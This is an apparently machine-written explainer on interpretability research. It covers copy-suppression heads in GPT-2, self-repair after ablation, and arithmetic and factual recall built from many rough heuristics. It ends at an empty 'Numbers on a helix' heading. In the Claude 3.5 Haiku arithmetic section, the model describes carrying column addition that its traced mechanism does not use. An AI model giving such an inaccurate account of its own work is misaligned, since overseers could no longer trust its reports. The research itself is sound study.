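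The 76.9% figure depends a good deal on the measure. When McDougall and colleagues instead used the absolute change in the model's loss on each token, the share fell to 45%. The same procedure also preserved more than half of the effect of many other late heads, although none scored as high as head 10.7. There is strong evidence that copy suppression is this head's main function, but the procedure isn't strict enough for 76.9% to be a precise measure of its share of the head's effect.

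Part of the remainder is probably a looser version of the same behaviour. In 42% of the cases where the head attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten it lowered most but wasn't first. The token it lowered most was usually closely related. After "America's private prisons", for example, the head lowers "prison" as well as "prisons".

### A new reading of the negative name movers

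Copy suppression explains why head 10.7 lowers the logit for "Mary". The name movers have raised that logit, so the residual stream at "to" predicts "Mary", and head 10.7 attends back to the name and suppresses it. McDougall and colleagues found that the negative heads' behaviour on IOI depends entirely on the name movers. The suppression is too weak to change the answer. Ablating the name movers weakens it further, which is one source of self-repair.

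The head looked harmful because of the IOI template, in which the token that the movers copy is always the right answer. Any head that suppresses copied tokens will work against the circuit on these prompts. In ordinary text the copied token is often wrong, and the head lowers the model's loss on average. But McDougall and colleagues found that it worsened almost as many predictions as it improved.

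The same account also covers the "anti-induction" heads that earlier researchers had found, which respond to a repeated sequence by lowering the score of the token an induction head would predict next. McDougall and colleagues scored heads from several model families on both IOI and repeated random tokens. Heads that suppressed the name in one task tended to suppress the repeated token in the other. One mechanism probably produces both behaviors, though separate case studies on narrow prompts would have described two.

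The same heads also affect the model's answers on a third set of prompts, used in *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024). In a prompt such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", the model can copy "Google" or recall "Apple". GPT-2 small gave the true answer only 4.13% of the time, and ablating heads 10.7 and 11.10 together cut that to 0.65%. The two heads favour the true answer by attending to the false one and lowering its logit.

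*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the heads respond to falsehood or only to copying. Multiplying the heads' attention to the false word by ten raised true answers from about 4% to 53%. When the prompt instead contained the true statement, so that copying would give the right answer, the same change made the model less accurate, and it gave the true answer less than 70% of the time. Boosting the corresponding heads in Pythia-6.9B also reduced true answers to below 70%, mostly with "the" or "also" in their place.

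Even the improvement on false statements came largely from copying. In 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the true answer was part of the subject's name, as "Microsoft" would be in a sentence about Microsoft Office. With the heads boosted, GPT-2 small gave the true answer on 71% of these prompts but on only 23% of the rest. The heads only suppress a candidate answer, so other parts of the model have to supply the right one.

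### Why models suppress copied tokens

McDougall and colleagues offer three explanations for why training produces these heads, and call all three speculative.

One explanation is that the heads calibrate the model's confidence. The loss for each prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose a model gives a copied token a probability of 0.90 and one alternative the other 0.10. Raising the copied token to 0.99 lowers the loss by about 0.1 if that token is right, but raises it by 2.3 if the alternative is right. The extra confidence lowers the average loss only if the copied token is right more than 96% of the time, so a head that makes very confident predictions less confident can be useful even if it usually lowers the probability of the right answer.

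Measurements on GPT-2 small fit this explanation. Most attention heads concentrate the output on fewer tokens and make the model more overconfident, while head 10.7 does the opposite. Results from a toy model that sorts lists also fit. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) reports that ablating the model's copy-suppressing head left accuracy unchanged but raised the loss slightly. That head works in parallel with the copying head and can't read its output, so it can't be correcting specific mistakes the copying head has just made.

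A head that lowers the logit of a token the model already favours will nearly always reduce the model's confidence, whatever the reason the head formed. Models can also reduce confidence more generally, through the "entropy neurons" that *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) describes in the last MLP of models with up to 7 billion parameters. These neurons write in directions that the unembedding maps to almost zero, which makes the residual stream vector longer without favouring any token. The final normalisation then divides by a larger number, so the differences between logits shrink and the model becomes less confident, but its top prediction rarely changes. Stolfo and colleagues found that entropy neurons also reduce confidence on repeated text, so calibration alone doesn't explain why a model would also have heads that pick out particular tokens.

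A second explanation is that the heads correct excessive copying. A word that has appeared once in a text is more likely to appear again, so early layers could learn a simple rule of raising the probability of every word seen so far. Later heads could then learn to lower the probabilities that this rule raises too much. McDougall and colleagues suggested checking models partway through training to see when each kind of head appears.

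Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, did much the same with Pythia models, whose developers released copies saved throughout training. Early in training, these models fall below chance on IOI. At step 2,000, Pythia-160M preferred "Mary" to "John" only 32% of the time, although its predictions of ordinary text were still improving. Nine more training runs, with different random seeds, data order or starting weights, all showed the same dip.

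Dahiya and Blondin traced part of the dip to a set of heads that copy the repeated name. When they replaced those heads' outputs with averages from prompts without a repeated name, the logit difference improved. Head 8.9, which suppresses "John" most in the finished model, was almost inactive at that stage, with less than 1% of its attention on the second "John". A thousand steps later that share was 85%, and the model had begun to recover. Transplanting the head's final weights into the step-2,000 model moved the logit difference from −0.75 to +0.85. In the 160M, 410M and 1B models, similar transplants closed 35% to 68% of the gap to the finished model.

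This is the best evidence so far that suppression develops in response to excessive copying, because it appears after copying does and corrects errors that copying caused. But it doesn't prove that one caused the other. Dahiya and Blondin point out that the training data could also explain the order. Testing this, they say, would require changing how copying develops and seeing how suppression changes.

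The Pythia head also has features of both mechanisms. It attends from the last position to the second "John", as GPT-2's inhibition heads do, but its output directly lowers the logit of "John". GPT-5's description would have fit this head quite well. The head may also redirect later heads.

The remaining explanation is that negative heads keep the model from simply repeating the current token. GPT-2 uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, so the embedding of "love" left in the residual stream raises the logit of "love" as the next token. Negative heads could cancel this effect. The strongest ones that McDougall and colleagues found were in models with a shared matrix, but Pythia has separate matrices and also has negative heads, so this can't be the whole reason. MLP neurons may also help suppress the current token. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that over 80%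 of neurons that respond to one particular token suppress that token.

### Suppression in larger models

In the larger models that researchers have checked, no head stands out as clearly as 10.7 does in GPT-2 small. McDougall and colleagues found copy-suppressing heads in the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2, but each had a much smaller effect, perhaps because the suppression is spread across more heads. On IOI, the Llama 2 heads didn't divide into those that raise the right name and those that lower it.

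Later studies of the competition between copied falsehoods and remembered facts found similar results. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) found that heads in Llama 3.1 8B are much less specialised than those in GPT-2 small or Pythia-6.9B. One head strongly favoured the false answer, while support for the true one was spread over several. In Pythia-6.9B, Campregher and colleagues found that some heads matter only for certain kinds of answer. Head 24.5 favours the true answer in some categories and the false one in others, so its average effect is close to zero and a search over the whole dataset would miss it.

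Suppression by neurons seems to be more widespread. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) describes neurons in GPT-2 medium that lower the probability of a group of related tokens, such as years. Oddly, they are far more active when the next token is a year. The paper attributes this to the neurons responding when a year is plausible but uncertain, which would make them another kind of hedge. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) found that such neurons were densest in the final layers of every model it covered, and *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) found them in the last layers of OLMo-7B.

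Attention can also suppress an answer because of what the prompt means. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) found that on negated questions, attention in the middle layers suppresses tokens related to the answer that would fit without the negation, such as "Europe" and "Europeans". This effect was weak, and the same layers more often built a representation of the negated idea, which contributed more to the final answer.

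*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest claim, that in most of the model families tested, each layer partly reverses what the previous one added to the residual stream. The researchers measured the cosine similarity between the vectors that neighbouring layers add, where 0 means unrelated directions and −1 means opposite ones. The average was about −0.2 in five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2. Layers further apart showed no such pattern. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction to match.

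Patrawala and colleagues interpret this as one layer adding candidate features and the next removing the ones that don't fit. The process is probably a different mechanism from copy suppression, though it resembles a larger-scale version of it. It involves attention and MLPs together, affects nearly every token, and is absent from GPT-2, the model family with the clearest example of a copy-suppressing head.

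## Backup components and self-repair

The three name movers in GPT-2 small contribute more to predicting the right name on IOI than any other heads, but when Wang and colleagues ablated all three, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads copied the name instead. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) repeated the experiment and measured a somewhat larger drop, from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct contribution of the eight backup name movers rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

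The backup heads all contribute more once the name movers are removed, but they behave differently from one another in the intact model. Four closely resemble name movers, two copy both names equally, one mostly copies the first "John", and one seems to copy the subjects of clauses.

### How to measure self-repair

A component's direct effect is the amount its output adds to the right token's logit when every later component stays fixed. If nothing later reacts, ablating the component should cost exactly that amount. Self-repair is the gap between the two:

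self-repair = direct effect removed − drop observed

Suppose a head contributes 3.0 to the logit of "Mary", but ablating it lowers that logit by only 1.0. The rest of the model has made up the other 2.0, so self-repair is 2.0. If the logit instead falls by 3.5, self-repair is −0.5, which means that later components depended on the head's output and contribute less to the logit without it.

The measure counts every later change that favours the answer, whatever its cause, so a positive value doesn't prove that another component has taken over the original component's function. It also works better for mover heads than for inhibition heads, which act through later heads and so have little direct effect on the output.

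### The Hydra effect

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) looked for self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. The researchers used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and ablated one attention or MLP layer at a time by replacing its output with its output from other prompts. Before and after each ablation, they measured how much every layer directly contributed to the model's top answer.

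"The Hydra Effect" found that, for most layers, ablating the layer changed the output less than the layer's direct effect would suggest. This was unexpected because the ablation might also break later layers, which would make the change larger. In the paper's examples, ablating one attention layer made a later one, layer 20, contribute much more than before. The effect is named after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

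The late MLPs also compensated for the ablation. In the intact model, many of them lower the logit of the top answer, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure, but they lowered it less with the attention layer ablated. After ablations in the middle layers, attention and the MLPs together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Attention did more of the repair after early ablations, but by layer 23 of 32 nearly all of it came from the MLPs. At that layer, the size of the direct effect explained 92% of the variation in how much the later layers compensated.

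McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to show why the two reactions are easy to confuse. Suppose a component adds x to the output. If a later component always cancels that x, ablating the first changes nothing because it had no net effect. Ablating the first also changes nothing if the later component is inactive until the first one fails and then supplies x itself. Only the second case is a backup in the ordinary sense, and telling the two apart requires looking at what the later component does in the intact model.

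### Self-repair on ordinary text

Templates and factual prompts cover a narrow range of text, and ablating a whole layer removes a large part of the model. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) therefore ablated single heads on ordinary text from the Pile, a large training dataset. They tested Pythia models, GPT-2 small and medium, and Llama-7B, using up to a million tokens per model. Most heads have a large direct effect on only a few tokens, so Rushing and Nanda averaged each head's results over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest.

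Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair in every model family, though the repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. When the same head was ablated, the rest of the model might make up for almost none of the lost effect on one token and more than all of it on another, so that the prediction improved. For head 20.14 in Pythia-410M, the direct effect had no clear correlation with how much ablating the head hurt the prediction. An average repair rate is therefore a poor predictor of how much repair will occur on any single prompt.

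Rushing and Nanda also traced the MLP reaction to individual neurons and described a mechanism they call anti-erasure. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The last MLP in Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, yet in over 40% of cases a single neuron compensated for at least 10% of the direct effect of head 30.8.

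Different neurons do the repair on different prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten repairers on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Besides the few large repairers, many other neurons in the layer changed slightly, in directions that largely cancelled out.

### How rescaling produces repair

The final LayerNorm causes some self-repair even when no other head or neuron changes its output. Just before the unembedding, it divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to the stream's length. A head that supports the right token usually writes in much the same direction as other components, so ablating it shortens the stream. LayerNorm then divides by a smaller factor, and every remaining contribution grows.

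For a head with nothing after it except this normalisation, the new logit is (S/S′)(logit + ΔDE), where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Subtracting the old logit gives

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

If a token has a logit of 15, a head contributed 1.0 of it, and the scaling factor shrinks so that S/S′ = 1.02, then the first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second is −1.02. The logit therefore falls by 0.72 instead of 1.0, so rescaling makes up 0.28 of the loss.

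In Pythia-160M, the attention heads and the MLP in each layer run in parallel, so no component comes after a head in the last layer. Any repair after ablating such a head must come from the normalisation. When Rushing and Nanda replaced head 11.2's output with outputs from other text, the normalisation's scaling factor fell on 91% of the tokens where the head had a large effect. It fell on 99% when they used an average output and on 100% when they used zero. For another last-layer head, zero ablation sometimes raised the right token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token.

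Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect. They capped the share for each token between 0 and 100% before averaging, because the raw ratios were too extreme. They present the estimate more as a sign that the mechanism matters than as a precise measurement.

Rescaling should matter less in most circuit studies, which measure a logit difference. The first term in the formula is large because it uses the token's whole logit. If we replace that logit with the average IOI logit difference of 3.56, the same 2% change adds only 0.07. More recent measurements also show a small effect. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, found that rescaling added at most 0.21 to the logit difference on IOI in GPT-2 XL, however many mover heads they ablated. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, examined compensation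 in models that judge statements true or false, and attributed at most 4.5% of it to rescaling.

### Is dropout the cause?

Self-repair doesn't require dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout had led GPT-2 to develop backup components, since its developers used the technique. But the model in *The Hydra Effect* repaired itself despite being trained without dropout. Dropout may still add to the redundancy in GPT-2.

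McGrath and colleagues conjecture instead that training updates may occasionally break a component. A model that can keep working when this happens would have an advantage during training, even if nobody ever ablates its components afterwards.

The layer-by-layer correction that Patrawala and colleagues found could also produce repair as a side effect, because ablating a layer would remove the next layer's reversal of it as well. But GPT-2, which lacks this correction, has some of the best-documented self-repair, so the correction can't be the general cause. Microsoft's Phi models lack it too, and Patrawala and colleagues tentatively link its absence to dropout.

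### True backups and released suppressors

Copy-suppressing heads weaken when the name movers are removed, so the model can appear to repair itself even though no head does anything new to compensate. This raises the question of how much self-repair works this way.

Gupta and colleagues ablated the heads that contribute most to the right name and split the repair exactly into contributions from reduced copy suppression, changes in all other heads and MLPs, and rescaling. With ten heads ablated in GPT-2 XL, the total repair was 0.97, of which reduced copy suppression accounted for 0.32 and the other heads and MLPs for 0.51. With twenty or more heads ablated, the other heads and MLPs accounted for at least twice as much repair as reduced copy suppression.

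They then ran the same test on six Pythia models, adjusting each ablation to remove a direct contribution of roughly 0.8 logits. The table gives the results in logits. For the last column, they also stopped the heads that had compensated most from doing so, by freezing them at their normal outputs.

| Pythia model | Contribution removed | Reduced suppression | Other heads | MLPs | Rescaling | Drop observed | Drop with backups frozen |
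|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.17 | −0.01 | 0.12 | −0.07 | 0.08 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.11 | −0.09 | 0.05 | −0.23 | −0.13 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.03 | −0.03 | 0.35 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 1.32 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.88 |

The three smaller models fully compensated for the loss, and their logit difference even rose slightly. In the 410M model, the compensation came mainly from reduced suppression, while in the 1B and 1.4B models it came almost entirely from other heads. A researcher who had studied only one of these models would have reached the wrong general explanation.

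In the three larger models, more than half of the loss reached the output. These models suppress the right name less to begin with, so they have less suppression to release. Standing suppression was about 25% of the logit difference in the 410M model and about 5% in the 12B model. The larger models still have backup heads. At 12B, freezing 34 of them increased the drop by 0.30, even though the heads outside the ablated and suppressing groups had a net response of only 0.07. Gupta and colleagues suggest that helpful and harmful responses partly cancel, but they haven't yet tested this.

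This trend was measured on one task, with one training run per model size, and only up to 12 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Still, it goes against the natural guess that bigger models repair themselves better because they have more backup components.

### One mechanism or several?

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair has a single explanation, which is that ablation releases opposition that was already present. They studied Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B on a task in which the model judges whether a statement is true. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which they call the core, account for slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict.

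They turned the core's signal down gradually instead of deleting it. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the stated fact, and defined a dose λ that sets the core neuron's value. At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal value, at λ = −1 its value on the partner statement, and at λ = 0 the midpoint between the two. They then measured how much each later component contributed to the verdict at each dose.

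A spare that switches on after a failure should contribute a constant amount until the signal gets weak enough, and then jump. A component that always pushes against the core should change steadily. The measurements were close to a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here E is the later component's contribution, "own" is the part of it that doesn't depend on the core, and γ is the slope. A negative γ means the component contributes more as the core's signal weakens. Of the 81 later components the core could affect, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two doses in between, with a typical error of 9% of each component's range. On IOI in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach followed the same law, all with negative slopes.

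This is good evidence against a sudden switch. Gong and colleagues likewise found that the backup heads in GPT-2 small respond more with each additional name mover removed. But a negative slope doesn't show that a head opposed the answer before the ablation. A head that adds 0.1 to the correct name when the name movers work and 0.4 when they don't also has a negative slope, even though it helps in both cases. The combined contribution of the GPT-2 backups was likewise positive before the ablation. When Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers and froze these backups at their normal outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57.

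Another experiment by Gupta and colleagues separates the two kinds of head more directly by leaving the mover heads running but hiding their output from selected later heads. The copy-suppressing heads reacted much as they do when the movers are fully ablated, which makes sense because they respond to the movers' prediction. The backup heads hardly reacted, so whatever triggers them must reach them through other components. "Released opposition" therefore describes the suppressors well but is misleading for many of the backups.

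Rushing and Nanda found that some of the backup name movers in GPT-2 small also move names in ordinary text, with nothing ablated. When they gave these heads the residual stream that the name movers read, the heads moved names on IOI prompts as well. Rushing and Nanda propose that several heads can do the same job, and that the first to do it leaves a signal that the job is done. Ablating that head would remove the signal, so a later head would do the job.

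Some heads do respond to their own output in this way. When Rushing and Nanda added the output of head 21.1 in GPT-2 medium back into its input, the more they added, the less the head contributed. They also list evidence against the proposal as a general account. In their experience, previous token heads and induction heads don't seem to have such substitutes, and circuits with several dependent steps, such as the one through the inhibition heads, are hard to repeat in later layers.

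### Could self-repair be an artefact of ablation?

Ablation can put a model into an internal state that no real text would produce and that training never prepared it for. Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that models had a dedicated self-repair mechanism, but became more cautious when they found that part of the effect was a by-product of normalisation.

Zero ablation is especially risky, as Ahmad and colleagues' dose scale shows. Suppose a core neuron's value is 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. The midpoint is 3, so setting the neuron to zero on the true statement corresponds to λ = −3. This inserts a signal for "false" three times as strong as the one a real false statement produces, instead of removing the signal for "true". On the false statement, the same ablation strengthens the existing "false" signal. Replacing the neuron's value with an average or with its output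 from another prompt usually does less damage, but the dose still varies from one prompt to the next.

Several results suggest that artefacts don't fully explain self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues found their straight lines at doses between −1 and 1, where the core neuron stays within its natural range. Gong and colleagues recomputed their results with the LayerNorm factors held at their normal values, and the backup heads kept about 80% of their increase in importance. They also ablated 16 other sets of three heads whose removal damaged the output by a similar amount, but this did not expose the name movers' backups. A general reaction to damage would have looked much the same whichever heads they removed.

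Self-repair also occurs after quantization, which developers often use to save memory by storing a model's weights at lower precision. Gupta and colleagues rounded only the weights of ten mover heads in Pythia-410M to 4-bit values, using deliberately poor settings. The heads stayed active, but their direct contribution fell by 1.70, while the logit difference fell by only 0.54. With better settings, the heads lost less, and 55% of the lost contribution reached the output in the 410M model, compared with 91% in the 12B model. A compression method that looks harmless on a small model may therefore do more damage to a large one.

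### What redundancy means for circuit studies

Ablation understates a component's importance when other components make up for its loss. Rushing and Nanda think this is often tolerable in circuit analysis, because the researcher only has to decide whether a component belongs in the circuit. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they stand out even if repair hides half of their effect. Borderline components are harder to classify. If only one of two equally important heads has a good substitute, they can end up on opposite sides of the threshold for inclusion.

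The substitutes are harder to find. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component on every measurement of individual components in the intact model. Their method, conditional co-ablation, therefore measures the effect of ablating each head twice, first with the name movers intact and then with them ablated, and ranks heads by how much the effect grows.

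The method scored 0.94 at picking out the known backup name movers, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. EAP-IG, applied to the intact model, scored 0.58. Part of this advantage arises because Wang and colleagues had originally chosen the backup heads by what they did after the same ablation. The evidence is weaker for other prompts and other types of head, where the rankings agreed with measured repair in eleven of twelve tests but the average correlation was only 0.12.

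A circuit can also pass a faithfulness test without containing any backup components. The stripped-down IOI circuit scored very well on faithfulness even though it had no backup heads or negative heads. In the completeness test, the model performed much better than the circuit after both lost the same heads.

Gong and colleagues measured this gap with the name movers removed. It was 0.47 for a circuit without the backups and 0.24 once they added the eight heads their method ranked highest, while adding eight random heads didn't help. The gap fell further, to 0.18, when they instead chose heads only by how much they mattered after the ablation. But ablating those heads disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text about three times as much as ablating the method's heads did. This suggests that many of them probably have more general functions than backing up the name movers, and that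 a smaller gap isn't enough to show that the right heads were found.

Some circuits may have no compact backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for backups to the circuits that distinguish living from non-living things in four models. The researchers removed each circuit's connections from the graph and ran EAP-IG again on what was left. The new circuits had almost no faithfulness. The paper acknowledges that this search could miss redundancy spread over many connections, but the result is still a reason not to assume that every mechanism has a backup because the name movers do.

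## Many rough heuristics in place of one algorithm

The IOI circuit has backups and heads that work against it, but its main steps form a short procedure. It finds the repeated name, steers attention away from it, and copies the other name. Several studies of arithmetic in language models have instead found many partial rules, each too rough to give the answer alone, even though people have a short procedure for arithmetic. The rules' contributions to the logits add up, and the right answer usually gets the highest total. Such a collection is a heuristic ensemble. Researchers disagree about whether the models really work this way or only appear to under certain tools.

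### What a clean algorithm would look like

To add 36 and 59 on paper, a person adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes down the 5, carries the 1, and adds 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. The same steps work for any two numbers. The opposite strategy is to memorise every sum, but a table for all pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 needs 10,000 entries and doesn't include 100 + 7.

A circuit for column addition should be easy to recognise. One part would produce the units digit, another would signal a carry, and a third would use that signal to produce the tens digit. Ablating the carry signal would cause errors in all the sums that need a carry and no others, whereas ablating one entry in a memorised table would cause an error in just one sum.

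Models such as Llama 3, though, read "226" as one token and have to produce the whole answer as one token too, so they can't work it out column by column as they write.

### The bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues looked for the arithmetic mechanism in Llama3-8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They used short prompts such as "226 − 68 =", covering all four basic operations, and kept only those the model answered correctly. In Llama3-8B, a simple classifier could predict the answer from the residual stream only at the last position, and only from about layer 16 of 32. From that layer on, the circuit contains only MLPs, so they examined the MLP neurons one by one.

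About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, are enough for high faithfulness, although the important neurons differ between operations. One neuron in layer 24 fires on subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond to results that leave a certain remainder when divided by a given number, or to problems whose first number is even. Neurons that respond to only one of the two numbers often write information for later layers instead of promoting answers directly.

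Rough rules like these can still single out one number when they are combined. For 226 − 68 = 158, suppose the 150-to-180 neuron adds 1 to the logit of each of the 31 numbers in its range. An invented second neuron adds 1 to all even numbers, and a third adds 1 to all numbers that leave remainder 3 when divided by 5. Only 158, 168 and 178 then have a total of 3. A fourth neuron that adds 1 to every number from 140 to 165 gives 158 the highest total, 4, though none of the four neurons computes 226 − 68.

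To match neurons to such rules, Nikankin and colleagues recorded each neuron's activation on every pair of numbers and multiplied it by the neuron's effect on the correct answer's logit. They then compared the prompts where this product was highest with the prompts that a given rule should cover. If the overlap was above 0.6, they assigned the neuron to that rule, and a neuron could be assigned to several. For each operation, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons matched at least one rule.

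That figure is impressive, but it partly reflects the method. The researchers wrote the list of rules after looking at the neurons, and an overlap of 0.6 leaves room for many exceptions. The labels do seem to hold outside bare equations, since *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) found that they mostly agree across symbols, word problems and code.

### What the ablations show

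In one test of the rules, Nikankin and colleagues ablated all the neurons that followed a certain rule, such as "the first number is even". Accuracy on prompts that fit the rule fell by 29 percentage points from an average of 95%, more than it fell on other prompts. The model still got most of the prompts that fit the rule right, partly because other rules also supported the answer and partly because neurons often failed to fire on prompts their rule should have covered.

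In the other test, they identified the rules that applied to each prompt and ablated the neurons that best matched those rules. This lowered accuracy much more than ablating the same number of neurons that followed other rules. In Pythia-6.9B, ablating 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they checked, from step 23,000 to step 143,000. They found no sign of an earlier mechanism that the heuristics had replaced.

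These ablations are the main evidence that heuristics produce most of the model's correct answers. The 0.96 faithfulness score is weaker evidence because it describes the whole circuit, including its attention heads, and doesn't depend on whether the labels are right. A high score is also compatible with several mechanisms, as in the mixed circuit that Rai and colleagues found. In that circuit, 15% of the connections came only from the arithmetic circuit and 55% only from the box circuit.

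The heuristics explain the model's mistakes less well. In a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, more heuristic neurons applied to the wrong ones, so the mistakes don't seem to come from too few rules applying. The neurons' total contribution to the correct logit was only slightly lower for the wrong answers.

### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of the company's production models, adds numbers. They trained a transcoder, a sparse network that imitates the model's MLP layers with more interpretable units called features. They then drew an attribution graph showing which features influenced others on a single prompt.

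For 36 + 59, the graph has two main paths:

- One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for numbers roughly as large as 36 and 59 activate a feature for sums near 92.
- The other path finds the last digit. A feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" activates features for sums ending in 5.

The number ending in 5 closest to 92 is 95, so the estimate only has to be within about five of the correct sum. Estimating the whole sum also makes a separate carry unnecessary, because the estimate already includes whatever the units add to the tens.

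The researchers tested the paths by suppressing features. When they suppressed the feature for "ends in 6", the model answered 98. The tens digit was still right, and the 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, although the same reasoning predicts 92. When asked how it had got 95, the model described ordinary column addition with a carried 1.

Features for pairs of digits work like entries in a small lookup table, and there is a mathematical reason to expect some intermediate step of this kind. Suppose a simple neuron reads the two numbers separately, so that its input is u(a) + v(b) plus a constant, and it fires when the total is positive. Call that total p(a, b). Then

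p(1, 4) + p(2, 3) = p(1, 3) + p(2, 4)

If each operand contributes separately to a neuron's input, the inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same total as the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the neuron fires for the first two, that total is positive, so the neuron must also fire for at least one of the other two. It therefore can't be a clean detector of sums equal to 5. The same limit applies to transcoder features, which makes it harder to tell whether the lookup table belongs to the model or to the transcoder.

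The digit feature also fires in citations, for example when the model predicts the year 1995 for volume 36 of a journal whose numbering counts from 1959. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

### Greater-than, examined again

The greater-than circuit had seemed tidier when Hanna and colleagues first studied it. They found neurons in GPT-2 small that raise the logits of years after the start year and lower those of earlier years. The AI interpretability company Goodfire later studied the same behaviour with transcoders in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*. Its researchers drew an attribution graph for one sentence, about a war that began in 1711, and picked the features with the greatest influence on the most likely end years. They then varied the start year to see how each feature affected every possible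 end year.

Some features are extremely narrow. One affects the answer only when the start year ends in 11, and mostly promotes years around 11. Another works only for start years from 06 to 14, where it promotes end years from about 10 to 30 and suppresses later ones.

The most influential feature for the answer "18" promotes large numbers, especially those above 60, almost regardless of the start year. This helps when the start year is 1711, because any year from 1712 to 1799 is acceptable, but for a war that began in 1790, it would still promote 1762.

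Other features have no obvious use in the task. The sixth most influential of 146 features for the answer "20" promotes even end years after odd start years, although a war that starts in an odd year can just as well end in one. In ordinary text, that feature responds most strongly just before the second half of a contrasting pair, for example on the "and" in "pros and cons". It may be a general feature for opposites that also responds to odd and even numbers. Another influential feature actually favours small numbers after small start years.

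So the mechanism looked like a comparison when described in neurons, but looks more like a collection of special cases when described in features. However, Goodfire chose the features from a single prompt, and suggests that combining many prompts might remove some of the distracting ones and leave a circuit closer to the original. There is also an unexplained mismatch between how two features affect the answer and what they respond to in ordinary text. The feature that affects the answer only for start year 11 responds to many other numbers, while the one that favours large numbers regardless of the start year seems to depend on earlier dates. A feature's direct effect on the logits may therefore be a poor guide to its role.

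### Facts as a sum of partial answers

Partial rules also turn up outside arithmetic. *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) studied how Pythia-2.8b completes prompts like "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". It found four kinds of component that each promote "Italy" along with wrong answers, whereas a single algorithm would look up the Colosseum, select its country and output only "Italy".

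Subject heads attend to "Colosseum" and promote things associated with it, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Relation heads attend to "country" and promote many countries, whatever the subject is. Mixed heads do both, and MLPs also promote many answers of the requested type. In an example with invented numbers, the subject heads add 2 each to "Italy" and "Rome", and the relation heads add 2 each to "Italy" and "Spain". Each group scores its two answers equally, but the total is 4 for "Italy" and 2 for each of the others.

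Chughtai and colleagues separated the groups by splitting each head's effect on the right answer into a part from the subject and a part from the relation, which is possible because a head's output is a sum over the tokens it attends to. They called a head a subject head if the subject's part was on average more than ten times as large as the relation's, and a relation head if the reverse was true. Patching the strongest relation heads didn't lower performance on average, which suggests that their output hardly depends on the subject. Preliminary results suggest that it depends on the subject more in larger models.

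Some subject heads promote a fact about the subject even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. On "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one still promotes "basketball". This complicates the account suggested by request-patching, in which the model first works out what the prompt asks for and then retrieves it. The request can still determine the answer, but it does so partly by adding support for one type of answer, not only by directing what the heads retrieve.

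Chughtai and colleagues call this pattern the additive motif. It requires that several components independently support the right answer, that they favour clearly different sets of tokens, and that their sum favours the right answer more reliably than any of them alone. They also point out that the usual methods can hide this pattern. In IOI, the model has to work out both that the next word is a name and which name it is. The logit difference measures only the choice between names, so the IOI study left unexplained how the model works out that a name comes next.

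### Numbers on a helix

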